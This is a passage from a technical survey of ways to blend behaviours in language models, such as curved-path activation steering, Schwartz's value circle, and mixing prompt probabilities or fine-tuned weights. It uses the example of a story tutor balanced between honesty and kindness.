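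A simpler precaution is to limit how far steering goes. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects activations from prompts on which a model already shows the target behavior, then measures how far they typically lie from their center. At each token, it steers as strongly as possible without going beyond the distance that covers 95% of those activations. Averaged over seven datasets, this steered better than two fixed strengths in all six models tested. But the method treats the activations as a solid, egg-shaped cloud. If they form a ring, as the months do, it treats the empty center as the most typical point, so it would not prevent steering to the midpoint of January and July.

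### From Monday to Thursday

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For weekdays, the experiment worked as follows:

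1. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each of 49 questions, at layer 28.
2. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point per day.
3. They kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven points.
4. They moved from one day to another in 50 steps, inserted each point into the model, and recorded the probability of every day, averaged over 16 questions.

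On the curved path, α blends positions along the curve instead of vectors. If u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days, and the function s turns a position into an activation, then

h(α) = s((1 − α)u₀ + αu₁)

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that are not neighbors. Near the midpoint, words unrelated to the question sometimes had more total probability than any single day.

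The curved path therefore produced a compromise in a model that outputs tokens. In the earlier addition experiments, a token model could have given the intermediate answer but instead split its probability between the two endpoints.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the probabilities that the model gives when nobody intervenes. They compared each output on a path, with probabilities pᵢ, to the nearest point on that second curve, with probabilities qᵢ:

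distance = −log(sum over i of √(pᵢqᵢ))

Identical outputs have a distance of zero. If a steered model gives Monday and Thursday 50% each, and the nearest natural output gives Monday 100%, the sum is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the distance is about 0.35. The table gives the total over the 50 steps.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
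| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the total was 2.8 times as high on the straight path as on the curved one. For weekdays, though, the straight path's total was 0.93, less than three evenly split outputs like the one in the example would contribute. So even the straight path must have given fairly natural outputs at most of its 50 steps, probably because each endpoint dominated on its own side of a short, disorderly transition.

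The comparison was not quite equal. On the straight path, the researchers replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while on the curved path they changed only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of what the model had computed from the question. Losing that information may have caused some of the straight path's trouble.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the curve matters. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a straight path and used a computer to adjust its points until the model's outputs passed through the days in their natural order. The adjusted path bent towards the fitted curve, although the adjustment used only the outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the curve, adjusted paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. Months and letters gave similar results, and ages a weaker one (0.47 compared with 0.24).

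### The right average with the wrong spread

A straight path can also produce predictions with the right average but the wrong spread. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model from activations where its predictions had a mean of 300 towards activations where they had a mean of 700. At both ends, the predictions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. When the mean reached 500 on the straight path, the predictions were spread much too widely. On a path that followed the manifold, they stayed close to a bell curve of the original width.

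An even mixture of the two original curves would also have a mean of 500, with a standard deviation of about 224. A blend that is partly a mixture would therefore have excess spread, as the straight path does.

Wurgaft and colleagues showed the same kind of fault in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path between the model's representations of two car positions, the model drew a blurred car or one with no clear position. On the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

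### Moving in two dimensions

The tutor's developer wants to adjust honesty and kindness separately, which requires a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with an artificial example. They assigned ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid, then wrote prompts of 2,048 words by wandering from each cell to a neighboring one. The model had to infer from the prompt alone which words were neighbors.

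The researchers fitted a curved sheet through the average activations for the 25 words. When they moved along one dimension of the sheet, the model's predictions moved up or down within a column of the grid, and when they moved along the other, the predictions moved within a row. Straight paths again made the predictions jump. A 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder gave the same result.

This is the independent control that steering towards one workplace value at a time did not achieve. But the experimenters built the grid to have two clean dimensions, and nobody has shown that a model stores honesty and kindness on a similar two-dimensional surface.

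### What the curve requires

To draw the weekday curve, Wurgaft and colleagues needed activations for Tuesday and Wednesday as well as for Monday and Thursday. They also had to know that the days form a loop, while letters and ages form a line with two ends. To draw a similar curve for the tutor, a developer would need replies already labeled as a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from honesty to kindness. Producing those replies would solve most of the problem, since the curve would only add finer steps between them.

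Weekdays are also unusual because the answer is a single word that names the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the more abstract concepts that still need testing. They expect those concepts to affect whole replies in ways that single-word probabilities do not capture.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labeled midpoints and a known order. The researchers trained a small network to position activations so that the distance between two of them matches the difference between the answers they lead to. The shortest path by this measure is usually curved in the model's own activation space. They compared this path with the straight path and the labeled curve on the same four tasks. Its total unnaturalness was 12 times lower than that of the better alternative for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months,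 but higher for letters and ages.

These ratios are hard to interpret because this time the new method replaced all 4,096 numbers, while the other methods changed only 64 directions. The new method also needs a short list of possible answers, such as the days of the week, to compare outputs, and no such list covers the replies a tutor could write about a story.

### Schwartz's circle of values

If values had a known order, a developer would at least know what should lie between two of them. Schwartz's circle is a candidate for that order. It places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) names the circle's two main oppositions as openness to change versus conservation, and self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. Thinking for oneself is opposite tradition, and caring for others is opposite achievement and power. The circle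 comes from questionnaires given in many countries, and even human answers match it only approximately.

Language models can reproduce the circle in their answers. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used prompts to assign values to models, then had them fill in a questionnaire. The relations between the answers formed the same circular pattern in every model. This is weak evidence about activations, and the models may simply have learned from their training text which values people hold together.

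Han and colleagues found that, inside a model, the directions shared by prompted and default values roughly matched the circle, but the directions that distinguish the two did not. A blend of prompted vectors would contain both kinds of direction, so part of it would not match the circle's order.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, made the most detailed comparison between the circle and steering vectors. They used 20 values, including some that split Schwartz's broader categories, such as benevolence, into parts. Their dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral towards it. They sampled 200 examples per value, made a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. If the values were evenly spaced on a perfect circle,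 neighbors would be 18 degrees apart and

expected similarity = cos(18° × steps between the two values)

The expected similarity is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites, which are ten steps apart. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the measured and expected similarities.

They tested seven ways of making the vectors. Four start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three look for a vector that makes the model choose the value-expressing answer, whatever its direction. The table shows the correlation with the circle and how many percentage points steering added to the share of value-expressing answers.

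| Method | Circle: Qwen3.5-9B base | Circle: Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Circle: Llama 3.1 8B base | Gain: Qwen base | Gain: Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From activations* | | | | | |
| Difference of averages (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Difference in separated features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
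| Gradual movement (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *From outputs* | | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

Vectors made from activations partly reproduced the circle, but vectors made from outputs almost entirely failed to. On Qwen, two of the three output-based methods still steered about as well as most of the other methods. So a vector can work as an endpoint without being sensibly related to other values, and testing each endpoint separately would not reveal this problem. But on Llama, three of the activation-based methods steered more than twice as well as the output-based ones, so vectors that reproduce the circle better sometimes also steer better.

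SphericalSteer rotates each activation towards the value without changing the activation's length. It did no better than adding a plain difference of averages, so preserving length brought no advantage here. However, the experiment steered towards only one value at a time, so it did not test moving between two.

The best correlation, 0.51, is moderate, with a pair's distance on the circle explaining about a quarter of the variation in the similarity ranks. The tutor would run on an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to be an assistant. For these models the best correlation is 0.33, which explains about a ninth of the variation. Size helps somewhat. With the difference of averages, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 base model tested, which has 0.8 billion parameters, to 0.46 in the 9B model.

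Some of the order may come from the data. Many examples have tags for several values, so neighboring values can get similar vectors just because they share examples. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the test on a sample in which about half the examples had a single tag. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of averages. The correlation without steering also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of examples may explain part of the drop. Rewording every question and answer had little effect on these two methods.

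### Steering one value and measuring the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested whether the circle predicts behavior. They steered the model towards each value in turn and measured how often it chose answers that express each of the other 19. Some vectors strongly affect all values, and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted both effects. They then grouped the pairs of values by their distance on the circle.

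If the theory holds, steering towards a value should help its neighbors most and its opposites least. Each method received a score for how consistently its effect declined with distance, where 1 is a perfectly consistent decline. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the output-based methods 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, while the output-based methods had negative scores, meaning their effects tended to grow with distance.

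Because of the subtraction, a negative effect on an opposite value means only that the value gained less than average, so it may still have risen. Abootorabi and colleagues also argue that a vector's fit to the circle predicts these side effects better than its steering gain does. The correlation was 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for steering gain, but with only 14 combinations of method and model, that difference is too small to settle the point.

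### What the circle implies for blends

Abootorabi and colleagues did not blend any values, so the consequences for interpolation are inferences from an idealized circle.

Neighboring values, such as caring for people close to you and concern for justice for everyone, should be easy to blend. The midpoint between these two keeps 99% of its length, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide, and steering towards one tends to favor the other. Because the two values are so close, changing α would make little difference.

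Opposite values should be much harder to interpolate between. Thinking for oneself and tradition are ten steps apart, so at α = 0.5 their vectors cancel, leaving only the average of all 20 values, which the researchers had subtracted. Steering a tutor this way would give it no information about how to weigh a student's own ideas against family customs.

Following the circle doesn't solve this problem. Halfway from independent thought to tradition, one route reaches power over other people and the other reaches caring. Neither is a balance between independence and tradition. The tutor's values have the same problem. Among the 20 values, the closest match to honesty is objectivity, which includes the pursuit of truth, and the closest match to kindness is caring. Objectivity and caring are four steps apart, and the value halfway between them is protecting nature.

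"Between" means different things for weekdays and values. Wednesday comes between Monday and Friday in the week. Schwartz's circle arranges values by which ones people tend to hold at the same time, so the points between two values are other values rather than compromises. A path from honesty to kindness would need its own order, running from blunt replies through tactful ones to flattering ones.

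A circle also leaves out much of what distinguishes one value from another. Research on emotions, which psychologists arrange on a circle by pleasantness and intensity, illustrates this loss. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that 171 emotion vectors formed such a circle without being fitted to human ratings. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar circle, but it fitted the axes to the model's own ratings of emotion words. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026), however, embeddings trained to lie on a circle became easier to interpret but worse at distinguishing similar emotions.

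### Curved paths between personas

The experiment closest to curved steering between value descriptions used personas. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) collected about 2,000 personas, three-quarters from a set of generated descriptions and the rest from literature. One was "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", which is partly a value description. The researchers put each description in the system prompt, had the model answer 40 questions, and averaged the activations at the end of the answers. They then subtracted the average for answers without a persona.

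The resulting vectors varied in roughly 15 to 23 independent ways, depending on the model, far more than the two dimensions of a circle. Xu and colleagues built a path between personas without needing to know the manifold's shape in advance. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbors, found the shortest chain between two endpoints, and smoothed it into a curve. When measuring distances, they gave more weight to directions in which personas rarely differ. Each part of the curve lies close to a persona that the model has played.

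The researchers tested 200 pairs of personas at ten points along each path, with at least 20 turns of dialogue per point. Consistency is the average similarity between replies at the same point. Steadiness is the share of steps in which a Big Five trait score moved towards the second persona. The table covers the 50 pairs where the curved path differed most from the straight one.

| Path | Llama 3.1 8B: consistency | Llama: steadiness | Qwen2.5 7B: consistency | Qwen: steadiness | Mistral 7B: consistency | Mistral: steadiness |
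|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Spherical | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Chain, not smoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Chain, smoothed | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

A score that went up or down at random would have a steadiness of about 0.5, so the straight path fails the test of steady change for these pairs. Spherical interpolation was only slightly better, which suggests the shortened midpoint is a small part of the problem. The smoothed chain did best, but about a third of its steps still went the wrong way.

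The advantage of curved paths depends on the pair. For the 50 pairs whose paths were nearly straight, all methods did about equally well. Xu and colleagues estimate that the curved path is most useful for about 60% of random pairs. Three people rated 100 dialogues for naturalness from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.82 for curved paths and 3.41 for straight ones.

The consistency scores are some evidence against a mixture, since a model that switched between two characters would give dissimilar replies at the same point. But a model dominated by one endpoint would also give consistent replies. The researchers did not check whether individual replies lay between those of the two personas, and the Big Five scores do not measure how a persona weighs honesty against kindness.

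The tutor's developer could copy the method by writing hundreds of descriptions of tutors, from brutal critics to flatterers, and passing the chain through them. The midpoint would then lie close to one of those descriptions, perhaps that of a tactful editor. The developer could instead put that description directly in the prompt. Xu and colleagues did not compare their midpoints with such a prompt, so it is unclear whether the curved path offers more than finer steps between existing descriptions.

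## Mixing the next-token probabilities of two value prompts

The tutor's developer can also combine the model's outputs without changing its activations. For every token of a reply, the model runs twice on the student's story and the reply so far, once with the honesty description in its prompt and once with the kindness description. A program then merges the two lists of next-token probabilities and picks a token from the result. This roughly doubles the computation, and the developer needs access to the model's probabilities as well as its text.

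### Two ways to average probabilities

Suppose the tutor can give one of three verdicts on a story: blunt, tactful or flattering. The honesty prompt gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the kindness prompt gives them 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The plain average, or arithmetic mean, gives a verdict x the probability

p(x) = (1 − α)p₀(x) + αp₁(x)

The program can instead average the logarithms of the probabilities. Converting back gives the geometric mean, where Z is the number that makes the results sum to 1:

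p(x) = p₀(x)^(1 − α) · p₁(x)^α / Z

Averaging the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, gives the same result. A logit differs from the log-probability only by a constant, and dividing by Z removes it.

| Rule | α | Blunt | Tactful | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
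| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

At α = 0.5, the plain average is mostly a mixture of blunt and flattering verdicts, while the geometric mean favors the tactful compromise. Only the plain average always keeps each verdict's probability between its values under the two prompts. The geometric mean can raise a probability above both values, as it does for the tactful verdict, but it keeps the odds of one verdict against another within the range set by the two prompts.

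The tactful verdict gains probability because each prompt gives the other's top verdict almost none. At α = 0.5, it is the most likely verdict only if its probability is above √(0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09 under both prompts. If each prompt gave it only 0.01 and gave its own top verdict 0.98, the geometric mean would give it about 0.05. The tactful verdict also loses its advantage if the prompts are less opposed. If each prompt gives 0.71 to its own top verdict and 0.10 to the other's, the tactful verdict gets 0.26 in the mixture and each extreme verdict gets 0.37.

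Both rules minimize a distance to the two prompts, but in opposite directions. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, prove that averaging log-probabilities minimizes

(1 − α) · KL(p‖p₀) + α · KL(p‖p₁)

where KL(p‖q) is the sum over x of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)). This is large when the blend often does something that one prompt almost never would. The plain average minimizes the same sum with p and the prompts swapped, which is large when the blend almost never does something that one prompt often would. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, accordingly call the geometric mean consensus-seeking and the plain average coverage-seeking.

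*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives an example of the same contrast on a continuous scale. Two evaluators estimate how often a model fails, one after seeing 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other after seeing 18 in 20. The geometric mean of their probability curves is the curve for 15 failures in 20. The plain average peaks near 60% and 90% and dips near 75%, where the geometric mean is highest.

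The geometric mean also lets either prompt nearly veto an outcome. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that an outcome with zero probability under one distribution keeps zero probability in the blend. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a prompt that forbids lying only makes lies very unlikely. Suppose the tutor would lie with probability 0.0001 under "Never lie" and 0.9 under "Make the student as happy as possible". At α = 0.1, it would lie 9% of the time under the plain average and about 0.03% of the time under the geometric mean. This is a strong reason to avoid the plain average when a developer wants one description to act as a near-absolute limit.

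### Whole replies and single tokens

The program can mix whole replies or mix at every token. To apply the plain average to whole replies, it picks the honesty prompt with probability 1 − α or the kindness prompt with probability α, and uses that prompt for the entire reply. The result is always a mixture of the two prompts' replies, but its average scores can make it look like a compromise. Chan and colleagues point out that the expected accuracy of such a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the two prompts' accuracies. The same holds for average honesty scores.

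Averaging at every token can produce replies that neither prompt would produce alone. If the tutor has just written "weak", the honesty prompt might make "throughout" more likely to come next, and the kindness prompt "in places". The result could be a tactful phrase or an inconsistent reply. If each of ten sentences were independently and equally likely to be blunt or flattering, only about one reply in 500 would have the same tone throughout. In practice, the text so far can make the rest of the reply more likely to follow one prompt, as in the generation collapse that Xiong and colleagues observed.

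Taking the geometric mean token by token can miss a compromise that is available for the reply as a whole. Suppose both prompts lead the tutor to begin with "Your" 90% of the time and "Although" 10% of the time. After "Your", the honesty prompt leads to "story fails" 99% of the time and "story shines" 1% of the time, and the kindness prompt does the reverse. After "Although", both always lead to the same tactful sentence. At α = 0.5, the token-by-token method gives the tactful sentence a 10% chance, because the program chooses the first word before the prompts disagree. Taking the geometric mean of the whole sentences' probabilities raises that chance to 36%.

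Chan and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for a conjunction, meaning people who are both. Compared with combining the probabilities of whole answers, combining them token by token gave more probability to bland endings such as "a great guy" and less to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 endings under the explicit prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-answer probabilities, but at only 0.090 with the token-by-token probabilities. For the tutor, a token-by-token geometric mean might similarly favor remarks that conflict with neither description because they say very little.

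No program can compute the whole-answer version exactly, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. Chan and colleagues approximate it by generating ten answers in parallel, dropping partial answers that the token-by-token rule has given too much probability and copying ones it has given too little. They tested this on three models by combining two prompts for the same task, such as writing database queries or solving school math problems. Rules that favor agreement between the prompts generally outperformed the better prompt used alone, though not on a multiple-choice exam. These tasks have right answers, and two prompts for the same task are more likely to agree on a right answer than on any particular wrong one, but descriptions of honesty and kindness have no shared right answer.

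### Gradual averages and sudden changes

Dekoninck and colleagues combined several prompts by averaging their log-probabilities, varying one weight at a time across 1,000 tasks. Traits such as cheerfulness and simplicity rose smoothly with their weights, often almost linearly, and the text stayed nearly as fluent as under single prompts. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether individual answers were moderately cheerful.

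In one example from the same paper, Llama 2 13B was asked what a UFO is. When a single prompt told it to be both human and alien, it answered like an alien. Averaging the log-probabilities from a human prompt and an alien prompt gave a mostly human answer, so the midpoint was not balanced. A third rule, which takes the larger of the two probabilities for each token, gave an answer with features of both, as a conjunction might. But this rule does not favor compromises, and among the tutor's three verdicts it would give the tactful one a probability of only 0.11.

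A smooth average can also consist of sudden changes in single answers. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, used the geometric mean to combine a model's predictions without a reference passage (α = 0) and with one (α = 1). For any two answers a and b, the blended log odds are

log odds(α) = (1 − α)ℓ₀ + αℓ₁

where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the logarithms of p(a)/p(b) at the two endpoints. If these have opposite signs, the model's preference flips at

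α = ℓ₀ / (ℓ₀ − ℓ₁)

With ℓ₀ = 2 and ℓ₁ = −1, for example, the answer flips at α = 0.67. On questions where the passage was right and Llama 3 8B was wrong without it, the share of correct answers rose from 2% at α = 0 to 71% at α = 0.75. Each answer was either right or wrong, but the share could rise gradually because different questions flipped at different thresholds. In the instruction-tuned model, most thresholds were near 0.5, so the share rose in almost a single step.

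A factual question such as the capital of France has no answer between "Paris" and a misleading passage's "Lyon", but the tutor can compromise between blunt and flattering by being tactful. With the probabilities in the three-verdict example, the tutor's most likely verdict under the geometric mean is blunt below α = 0.33, tactful from 0.33 to 0.67 and flattering above 0.67. Under the plain average, it switches directly from blunt to flattering at α = 0.5.

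Some methods let the weight change at every step. Jiang and colleagues shift the weight towards the passage when the run with the passage is more confident, and away from it otherwise. When the passage was wrong, this raised the share of correct answers from 1–5% to 16–33%. In *Persona Switch*, Kim, Yang and Jung compare the outputs from a role-play prompt and an ordinary prompt at each step and keep the more confident one instead of averaging them. Both methods rely on confidence, which can help identify the true answer but can't determine how much honesty should count against kindness.

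### Opposed descriptions of a trait

*Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of blended value prompts. It uses one prompt for each extreme of a personality trait and combines the next-token probabilities from the two prompts. One of the traits, honesty-humility, is close to a value. Its high-trait prompt includes "You are honest in your interactions" and "You adhere to the laws and are uninterested in a lavish lifestyle".

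They compared the plain average with a form of contrastive decoding, a technique that amplifies the difference between two sets of predictions. If α is the weight of the high-trait prompt, their formula becomes

p = softmax(α · p_high + (1 − α) · p_low)

As printed, the formula applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits, which cannot work over a full vocabulary. Even if the high-trait prompt gave one token a probability of 1, the formula would give that token less than 0.003% at α = 1 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The experiments therefore probably used logits or log-probabilities, or limited the choice of tokens. With logits, the formula is the geometric mean for α between 0 and 1 and extrapolates outside that range.

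For personality questionnaires, Yeh and colleagues paired each trait prompt with a neutral one containing opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". As α rose, the model's answers agreed more with the target trait under both rules. The answers changed gradually under the contrastive rule but tended to jump between extremes under the plain average. The three-verdict example suggests a reason, at least if the model gives its most likely answer, since only the geometric mean then passes through the middle verdict.

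However, the two rules covered different ranges. The plain average ran from α = 0 to 1 and the contrastive rule from −9 to 1, so only a tenth of the contrastive range was interpolation. A gradual change across that whole range means much of the change happened below α = 0, where the formula pushes the model away from the trait prompt. The comparison therefore does not show that the contrastive rule is smoother between the two prompts.

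### Payouts in the dictator game

Yeh and colleagues then had a model play the dictator game with $100, using only the contrastive rule. Payouts correlated with the weight of the high-trait prompt at 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. Studies of people have found the same order.

Yeh and colleagues used settings from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, which correspond to α = −29, −19, −9, 1, 11, 21 and 31. At α = 1 the model follows the high-trait prompt alone, and every other setting is extrapolation, so no setting blends the two prompts. The correlations therefore show that amplifying the difference between two prompts can change a decision, but they don't show what happens between the prompts.

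The correlations also don't show whether the payouts changed gradually. A player that gave $0 at the lowest three settings and $50 at the other four would produce a correlation of 0.87, higher than any measured. Yeh and colleagues plot payouts at each setting with the standard deviation across different orders of the prompt's sentences, but they don't list individual payouts, so it is unclear whether these were moderate. Testing for a compromise would require individual payouts at settings such as α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

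In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to estimate α from the model's responses in three economic games, with α between −9 and 3. Its typical error was 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the trait, compared with about 3.6 for always guessing the middle of the range, so the responses did carry information about α. But the two prompts are only 1 apart on this scale, so an error of this size could hide any differences between blends.

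### Choosing a city in a board game

Yeh and colleagues also tested the contrastive rule on Pandemic, a board game in which players cooperate to stop outbreaks of disease. The other player suggested going to one city, while a threat report pointed to another. One prompt told the model to prioritize social relations and the other to prioritize tactics. As the weight of the tactical prompt rose, the model followed the other player's suggestion less often, with a correlation of −0.82 and a rank correlation of −0.94. Its explanations also used words such as "together" less often and mentioned the threatened city more often.

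Mixing consistently changed how often the model recommended each city, but no city would be a compromise between the two recommendations. The model's explanations could weigh both considerations at once, so they would be a better place to look for one.

A last experiment used blends to predict one human player's moves over 25 turns. It included real interpolation, with the plain average at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers tested two Gemma 3 models, each choosing among three or five candidate plans. The best combined setting predicted the moves slightly better than the tactical prompt alone in three of the four cases and worse in the fourth. In one case, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 5.00 to 4.84. But in that case the plain average at α = 1, which should be identical to the tactical prompt alone, scored 15.79. This discrepancy is much larger than the gains, so the gains are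 little evidence that blending helps.

### Amplified prompts

Extrapolation is useful when a model barely follows a prompt. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast the logits from a custom prompt with those from a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". When told to act as a student who is bad at math, Qwen2.5 14B still solved 91% of the problems. Extrapolating reduced this to 31.5% at α = 2 and 11% at α = 3. A blend of the two original prompts would have failed the test of correct endpoints, because the model hardly responded to the student prompt.

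The side effects grow quickly. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, where α = 1 is the custom prompt alone. The last column gives the share of legitimate questions that a specialized assistant, such as a medical one, agreed to answer.

| α | Steerability towards personas (0–1) | Strict instruction following (%) | Legitimate questions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 71.8 | 98.9 |
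| 2 | 0.82 | 80.3 | 72.5 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 76.7 | 43.9 |

Jiang and colleagues found that the generated text deteriorated at α = 2, even when the passage supported the model's own answer. Llama 3 8B kept writing after it had answered, Qwen2.5 7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores. If Yeh and colleagues used plain logits, their highest setting in the dictator game, 31, was far more extreme, so some of the payouts may come from damaged text.

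Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, applied contrasts to goals that resemble values: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. For each goal, a language model wrote one prompt that encourages it and one that discourages it, after seeing replies with high and low scores. The probability of each token is then proportional to

sum over goals of wᵢ · p(token | encouraging prompt i) / p(token | discouraging prompt i)

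where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. The program considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the encouraging prompt, which guards against the kind of nonsense that Mistral produced. Even with all the weight on one goal, the model runs on an amplified version of that goal's prompt, so this method blends two exaggerated endpoints.

Changing the weights on the prompts produced a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness in two small models, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B. When Fu and colleagues removed the discouraging prompts for Phi-2, leaving a plain average of the encouraging ones, the trade-offs were worse throughout. Because the scores are averages over many replies, they don't show whether each reply balanced the two values or whether some replies favored one value and some the other.

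## Training a model so that intermediate settings mean something

The models in the earlier experiments were not trained to handle blends, so nothing defined what α = 0.5 should mean. A developer can train two copies of a model, one for each endpoint, and blend their weights, but this still leaves the intermediate settings untrained. A developer can instead train one model directly at intermediate settings, so that α = 0.5 has its own target. Experiments with these methods use writing styles, personality traits, facial expressions and, closest to values, rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

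### Averaging two trained copies

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new data. Suppose the tutor's developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on honest reviews and another on kind ones. If θ stands for the original weights, and Δ₀ and Δ₁ for the changes made by the two rounds of training, the blend is

θ(α) = θ + (1 − α)Δ₀ + αΔ₁

The shared starting point matters because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two units, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. Swapping the units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. But averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Networks trained from different random starting points can differ in this way. Fine-tuned copies of one model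 usually don't, because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange the units.

If the weight changes are small enough, the model's logits move roughly in proportion to them. Averaging the weights then approximates averaging the logits, which gives the geometric mean of the two copies' probabilities. This tends to favor replies that are likely under both copies.

### Dials between opposite styles

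In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) studied such blends using low-rank updates, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that builds the change to each weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. They trained ten versions of Llama 2 7B, one for each extreme of simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor. For example, the simple version learned from children's stories and the complex one from chapters of novels. Each blend continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier estimated the probability that each text was polite, formal and so on.

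All five average scores rose smoothly with α. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly, while sentiment and humor hardly changed near one or both ends. The blends predicted ordinary text at least as well as the worse of their two endpoints. Extrapolation worked down to about α = −1 and up to about α = 2, beyond which the scores became erratic and the text deteriorated.

These blends pass the test of steady change, but an average politeness of 0.5 could still come from a mixture of polite and rude texts, or from partly undoing the training. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that the midpoints were generally closer to the original model than the endpoints were, and they expect the original model to be fairly neutral in style. Neutral is a sensible midpoint between polite and rude, but a tutor with half of its honesty training and half of its kindness training may not be tactful.

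The researchers also combined all five dials, giving each a share of the total. Turning one dial usually had little effect on the other four scores. The exceptions involved humor and formality, because some models trained for another style also scored high on these. In those cases, the evenly mixed model was the most neutral, and a score stopped following its dial once the other style's share passed about 0.4 to 0.6.

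### Adding up personality traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a "personality vector", then added α times this vector to the original weights. They made ten vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, one each for high and low levels of every Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues per vector. When they added one vector at a time, with α up to 2, the trait's questionnaire score correlated with α at more than 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

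Adding five vectors at once weakened control. The table gives the average correlation between the requested level of a trait and two measurements of it.

| Method | Questionnaire | Language of a self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with graded adjectives | 0.83 | 0.29 |
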